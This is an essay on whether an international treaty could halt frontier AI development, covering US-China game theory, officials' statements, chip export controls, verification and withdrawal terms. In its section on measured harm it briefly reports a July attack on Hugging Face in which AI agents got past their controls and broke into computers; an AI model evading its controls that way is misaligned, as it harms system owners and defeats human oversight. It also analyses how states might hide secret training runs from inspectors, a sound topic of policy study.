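In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), the MIRI draft's lead author, says that the AI industry is something like one and a half orders of magnitude (about 30 times) larger than the CFC industry was. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion, but these figures differ by a factor of 400.

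But a market's size usually means a year's sales, while the value of a company's shares reflects all its expected future profits. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $68 billion a year, nearly seven times Scher's figure for CFCs, and OpenAI's ran at about $50 billion. Adding other developers and the chipmakers would bring the ratio closer to Scher's 30 than to 400.

An industry's size indicates how hard it can fight a limit, which matters for a treaty's politics, but it is a poor measure of what a country would lose from the limit. Producers bore only a small part of the cost of ending CFCs. With AI, too, most of the loss would fall on users, who would miss out on benefits they don't have yet, so today's sales are a poor guide to its size.

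### Three readings of the contest

A country's net gain also depends on what its rival does. Suppose, in invented units, that developing frontier AI is worth 5 to each of two equal countries that does it. Being ahead of the other adds 10, and being behind subtracts 10. Each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whichever one caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is *q* if one country develops frontier AI and 1.5 times *q* if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety.

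| | The other country stops | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0 | −10 − 100*q* |
| **Race** | 15 − 100*q* | 5 − 150*q* |

Changing *q* alone turns the contest into a different game.

| Value of *q* | What each country prefers | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3% | Both racing to both stopping | New evidence of danger, or payments |
| 3.3% to 15% | Racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stopped | Inspections and penalties |
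| 15% to 30% | Stopping if the other stops, racing if the other races | Inspections each side can trust |
| Above 30% | Stopping whatever the other does | Nothing more |

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma. The third is an assurance game, in which nobody wants to cheat but each side fears that the other will move first. At a *q* of 20%, a country does better by stopping only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Inspections can raise that confidence, and penalties matter much less than in a prisoner's dilemma.

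Scher gives a reason to expect an assurance game. He says nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, so no one would gain by building it first. In the example, this is a claim that *q* is high. A government that thinks *q* is 2% has no reason to agree, and the two governments may estimate *q* differently. If American officials put *q* at 20% and Chinese officials put it at 2%, China would race, and so would the United States, because being left behind would be worse.

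The value of the lead also matters. If being ahead is worth 40 instead of 10, and being behind is worth −40, the prisoner's dilemma persists up to a *q* of 45%. Even two governments that both think the danger is grave would then need penalties, because each would be tempted to cheat. A country that expects to win even if both race would also prefer racing at higher risks. With the lead worth 10, it would prefer racing to a mutual stop at any *q* below 10%.

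### What the United States has said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of AI talks with China, said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). On that view, the lead is so valuable that the contest would be a prisoner's dilemma even for someone who thought AI dangerous.

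Trump went further in a September call with Nvidia's chief executive, saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He suggested that critics were helping people who wanted to stop the technology, possibly including China. VOA reports that he was a little more guarded at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching.

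On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The accord, AP reported, calls for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the reported terms do not limit training.

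Some members of Congress see the national interest differently. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence, and Casar and Sanders have their bill for a permanent ban. The Senate as a whole voted to state its position on ozone in 1987 and on climate in 1997, but it has held no such vote on an AI treaty, so its position is unknown.

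Public pressure has been stronger on a more local problem, data centres. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions on them at a record pace in 2026, after years of offering tax breaks to attract them, because residents objected to electricity costs, water use and noise. Pennsylvania's governor ordered developers who want state permits to make legally binding promises on energy costs and the environment. These rules might slightly slow the growth of computing capacity. But people who object to a data centre next door may have no view on a treaty, and developers can build in another state or country instead.

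### What China has said

China has rejected calls to slow AI development. Asked about them on 14 September, the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In early December Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He said that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another", and that regulation should aim to make systems trustworthy, according to Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

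Taken at face value, these statements put China in the group that prefers racing, but the September reply was to a particular offer. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei used his essay to ask Washington for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, along with the restrictions on chip sales. A government that rejected a plan to keep it behind might accept one that bound both sides equally, so the September reply is weak evidence of how China would respond to an equal agreement. Gao's remarks are stronger evidence because he objected to slowing down as such, but he is an adviser and does not set policy.

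Chinese officials also acknowledge some of the danger. The internet regulator's updated safety framework warns that AI could make large-scale cyberattacks easier, and calls for monitoring whether the technology could escape human control. The state newspaper Global Times, while attacking Amodei, argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. According to Mint, the government treats AI as a tool for growth and national power, and senior figures in the Chinese industry have generally not asked for a slowdown.

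### The dialogue between them

At Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, soon said that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

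Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

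Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks includes this agreement. According to Rediff (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, said that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent said on the same occasion that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

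So far the two governments have agreed on steps that slow neither country's progress in AI. A rule against autonomous military decisions resembles an assurance game, since neither side wants a machine to start a war, while a limit on training would require each to give up something it values. Talks without commitments have led to both successful and unsuccessful treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to cooperate on ozone research, required no cuts and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The 1992 climate convention also required no cuts and led to the Kyoto Protocol.

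### No ozone hole for AI

Ozone policy moved quickly after 1985 because scientists had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica from the ground and by satellite, and anyone with the same instruments could check their results. The loss threatened to cause more skin cancer, a disease doctors already treated. Even so, scientists took until 1988 to tie the hole to CFCs. The Council of Economic Advisers could favour limits even using the industry's figures, whereas for AI, whether an official would favour limits depends on whose figures they use.

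AI has produced some measured harm. After the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators could count the agents and read their messages. The attack shows that AI systems can get past their controls and do damage, but people who accept that can still disagree about whether a later system could kill everyone. The ozone hole was an early stage of the harm that atmospheric models had predicted, whereas nobody knows whether an AI breaking into computers is an early stage of a catastrophe.

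Covid-19 is another comparison. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he adds that few people think this response was the best one. They did so while hospitals were filling up. If the worried researchers are right, the risk from AI is several times higher, but AI has not caused deaths on that scale, so people have had no similar reason to change what they do.

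Scher similarly says that most governments see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but that AI does not yet have that reputation. A serious accident could change this quickly, as the ozone hole did for CFCs, if the two governments agreed on what had happened. The incident channel could help them agree, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents the governments would report or what they would tell each other.

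## Enforcing an AI agreement: chips, verification and payments

The American–Chinese dialogue has not yet produced any limits to enforce. If it did, each government would need to trust that the other was complying, and both would want to stop development from moving to a third country. The Montreal Protocol's members dealt with the second problem by restricting trade with outsiders and paying poorer countries to join. Restricting access to advanced chips could put similar pressure on most of the world, though much less on China. Verifying compliance would be harder for AI than it was for CFCs.

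### What members could refuse to sell

Members of an AI agreement could deny non-members finished chips, the use of chips in data centres abroad, and the machines and spare parts that chip factories need. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of that supply, so the penalty *p* in the tipping formula would be large. Customs officers can also recognise chips, as they could refrigerators containing CFCs.

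The threat is credible because the members would lose little by carrying it out. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling its H200 chip to China, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

An embargo on chips works more slowly than one on CFCs, however, because a chip can run for years without resupply, while a leaking air conditioner soon needs more refrigerant. The embargo limits how fast an outsider's computing power grows, but the outsider can still use the chips it already has.

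### The American controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce that rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes the gap this left. Data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, and Chinese companies rented the chips in them over the internet.

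The Commerce Department moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not say, the government treats the supplier as knowing that it needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, bringing the number of countries under such controls to about 45.

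*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the limit on remote access equals the computing power of about 750 H100 chips. The MIRI draft is stricter and would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. At full speed, 750 H100s could reach the draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

Washington has also approved selling China some of the chips it worries about. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved sales of nearly 880,000, on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia seems to have delivered only a small part of them before it stopped all H200 shipments to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Blackwell, a more advanced generation, in two or three years. Other chips reach China illegally. The Straits Times'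 *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips abroad.

Montreal's trade restrictions were useful because a country could escape Article 4 by joining the treaty, or by showing that it met the limits anyway. China cannot escape the chip controls by limiting its own training runs, because Washington's purpose is to preserve the American lead, and the United States accepts no limit in return. The controls therefore give China no reason to change its behaviour. The US government also uses them for bargaining. It issued the November rule as Trump set off to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or imposes technology curbs before such meetings.

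A treaty could still reuse much of the system for enforcing chip export controls. Suppliers are learning to check their customers' customers, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The Commerce Department has warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which is close to what Montreal's members threatened. Governments would have to change the export rules so that any country that accepted the limits and the inspectors could buy chips.

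### China's own chips

The November rule hurt Chinese companies immediately. Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might build fewer data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap soon. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

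A smaller share of China's computing power is at risk than these complaints suggest. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that Chinese firms would be renting the equivalent of about one million H100 chips abroad by the end of 2026. It estimated that this would be a quarter of China's total (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The figures imply the equivalent of about three million H100s inside China, which no export rule can reach.

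China is also making itself harder to threaten. Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, and other suppliers already had the rest. Beijing has urged firms to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. Treasury Secretary Bessent remarked on how few H200s China was ordering, though he thought its own chips were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A scholar who advises the Chinese government called the American curbs "a window period to grow ourselves". If he is right, each year of controls for the sake of rivalry weakens the threat that could be used to enforce a later treaty. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less chipmaking equipment. That would slow China's progress but also give it more reason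 to develop its own chips.

China could retaliate too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and in 2025 it showed it was willing to restrict their export. An embargo is therefore much better suited to small countries outside the agreement than to China. Between the two leading countries, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side stopped complying as well, which deters cheating only if each side finds out about it in time.

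### Counting tonnes and counting chips

Members of the Montreal Protocol report each year how many tonnes of each chemical they make, import and export. Most of the chemicals came from a modest number of factories, and scientists can check the world total by measuring concentrations in the air. They detected illegal CFC-11 production in China this way, but only about six years after emissions began to rise.

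Chips are easier to count at the factory than CFCs, because a plant for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and depends on machines from a single company, while an illegal CFC plant can be small and cheap. But a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas a company can use the same chip to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Inspectors would therefore have to learn what the chips were being used for, and they could not detect a training run by sampling the air, as they can CFC emissions.

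Al Ramiah and colleagues collect methods that cover different parts of the problem. A register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the day it left the factory. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and compare their electricity use with what the operator declared. They could also measure the traffic between racks of chips to detect training, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running one usually needs only a small group.

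Limits could also be built into the chips. A chip with an offline licence would stop working after a set number of operations until its owner entered a new code. Another kind of chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed set of other chips, so nobody could add it to a large training cluster.

| Method | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | How many chips exist and who has them | Smuggled chips and those sold before the register began |
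| Customer checks | Who rents computing power | Front companies, and orders divided among several providers |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | Undeclared sites, and work done between visits if operators alter the records |
| Limits inside chips | Whether a chip has exceeded its allowance | Chips without the feature, and tampering |
| Cap on training compute | Whether a declared run was too large | Better training methods |

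Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of these methods, especially changes to the hardware, are not ready for use. Even if new chips had such limits tomorrow, the millions already installed would lack them for years. Inspections could start sooner, but companies would fear for their trade secrets and armies would refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that countries accepted nuclear inspectors, an unprecedented degree of outside control, because their leaders strongly believed in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. No American or Chinese leader has said anything comparable about AI.

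How much the gaps matter depends on the size of the run that members are trying to prevent. The next table estimates what a secret project would need to finish a run in a year. It assumes that an H100 works at a third of its maximum speed, which is typical of large runs, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Size of the secret run | H100 chips needed | Electricity | Equivalent in average American homes |
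|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the MIRI draft's cap) | 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 120 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (roughly a recent frontier run) | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 |

The largest project would be difficult to hide from satellites or electricity company staff, while the smallest would fit in an ordinary office building. If training efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, the project in the last row would need only about 11,000 chips after two years instead of 100,000, and inspectors might not find a project of that size.

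### One secret run

The damage from CFCs rises roughly in proportion to the tonnes released. The illegal CFC-11 added about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than 5% of emissions at their peak, and probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. A treaty that stopped 99% of CFC production therefore got about 99% of the benefit. An AI agreement might get very little from 99% compliance, because a single system could cause a catastrophe. If members registered ten million chips and lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the largest run in the table.

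The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for more than fifteen years. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. The case shows that a government can hide a large project for a long time, though it does not show that inspection fails, because the convention had no inspectors.

Supporters of an agreement can answer that it should be compared with an open race. Suppose a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an agreement leaves a 20% chance that somebody cheats successfully. If a secret project is as dangerous as the race, the agreement reduces the risk to 2%. If the secret project is two and a half times as dangerous, because its staff are hurried and nobody outside checks their work, the risk is 5%. A secret project would also have fewer chips and researchers than an open one, so it would probably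 move more slowly and give the other members more time to find it.

This reply is more convincing to a government that fears AI itself than to one that fears its rival. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead, a 20% chance of losing the lead to a secret Chinese project may look worse than an open race that the United States expects to win. A government that feared its rival more would want much better inspection before it signed.

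### How many countries have to agree

An AI agreement may need only two or three countries at first, whereas Montreal eventually needed nearly all of them. In the earlier coalition model, a group of 60 falls apart because any member can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. If only the United States and China can build frontier AI, neither can do this, because the agreement ends when either leaves. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to help restrict chips, and Finke assumes a wider group of China and the NATO countries. With fewer countries, there are also fewer that might cheat. If each country had a 1% chance of completing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2% with two countries and 63% with a hundred. The number of countries needed may grow, because better training methods would bring dangerous systems within reach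 of more countries each year.

### What states could gain by joining

Access to permitted AI models is a weak reward for joining when anyone can download good ones. The computing power to run them is scarcer, so members could offer a country advanced chips, or investment in a data centre, if it let inspectors in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, promising help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The United States already does something like this with chips for political reasons. Under the November rule, most chip sales to the United Arab Emirates still need a licence, but the default is to approve it.

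For most countries this would probably be enough, because they have no frontier developer to restrain and so would give up little by joining. China would want far more. In the earlier example of two racing countries, suppose American officials put the danger at 20% and Chinese officials put it at 2%. By its own estimate, China gets 2 if both race and 0 if both stop, so a payment of 3 for stopping would make the agreement worthwhile. The United States expects −25 from a race, so it would be willing to pay 3. But if China could cheat without being caught, it would take the payment, however large, and race anyway. Payments therefore work only with inspection.

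The obvious inducement to offer China is an end to the chip controls. Chinese firms could then serve customers with the best hardware while both countries limited training. But any chip sold for running models could later help to train one, so ending the controls would shorten the time China needed to build a dangerous system if it left the agreement. Selling only chips with built-in limits would reduce this problem, once such chips existed.

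Governments could also promise to share the benefits of later, safer AI. A country that distrusted the leaders would put little value on the promise unless it took part in the work. Finke considers a single international development project, in which members would do so. He thinks the project would take perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any one member.

### Leaving the agreement

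Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. For a cap on training compute, he recommends a term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He admits that, with a fixed end date, developers who expected the cap to lapse would spend the last months preparing to exceed it.

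A member could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind an outside country that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when building began would be free to resume training before the outsider could begin its own. He would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

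Four months protects members against an outsider but gives them little protection against each other. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, and its first new battleship entered service seven years later, in 1941. A country leaving an AI agreement would already have its chips, because the agreement would have let it run existing models on them. China has the equivalent of three million chips, and on the assumptions in the table, a tenth of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

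The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this problem by setting a minimum breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Caps on centrifuges and stored uranium raised that time from two or three months to about a year. Some advocates of an AI pause want a minimum breakout time of two or three years for dangerous AI systems. They choose a longer period because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and because each better model speeds up work on the next.

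Even a one-year breakout time would require severe limits on chips. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a member could keep only about 100,000 chips capable of joining a large training cluster, roughly 3% of what China has at home and a far smaller share of what the United States has. Members would have to destroy the rest unless their hardware prevented large-scale training. Governments could instead delete the newest models, so that a country that left the agreement would have further to go, provided it had not kept a copy.

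A long breakout time also does not stop a country from leaving an agreement. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and within a few years its breakout time had fallen to weeks.
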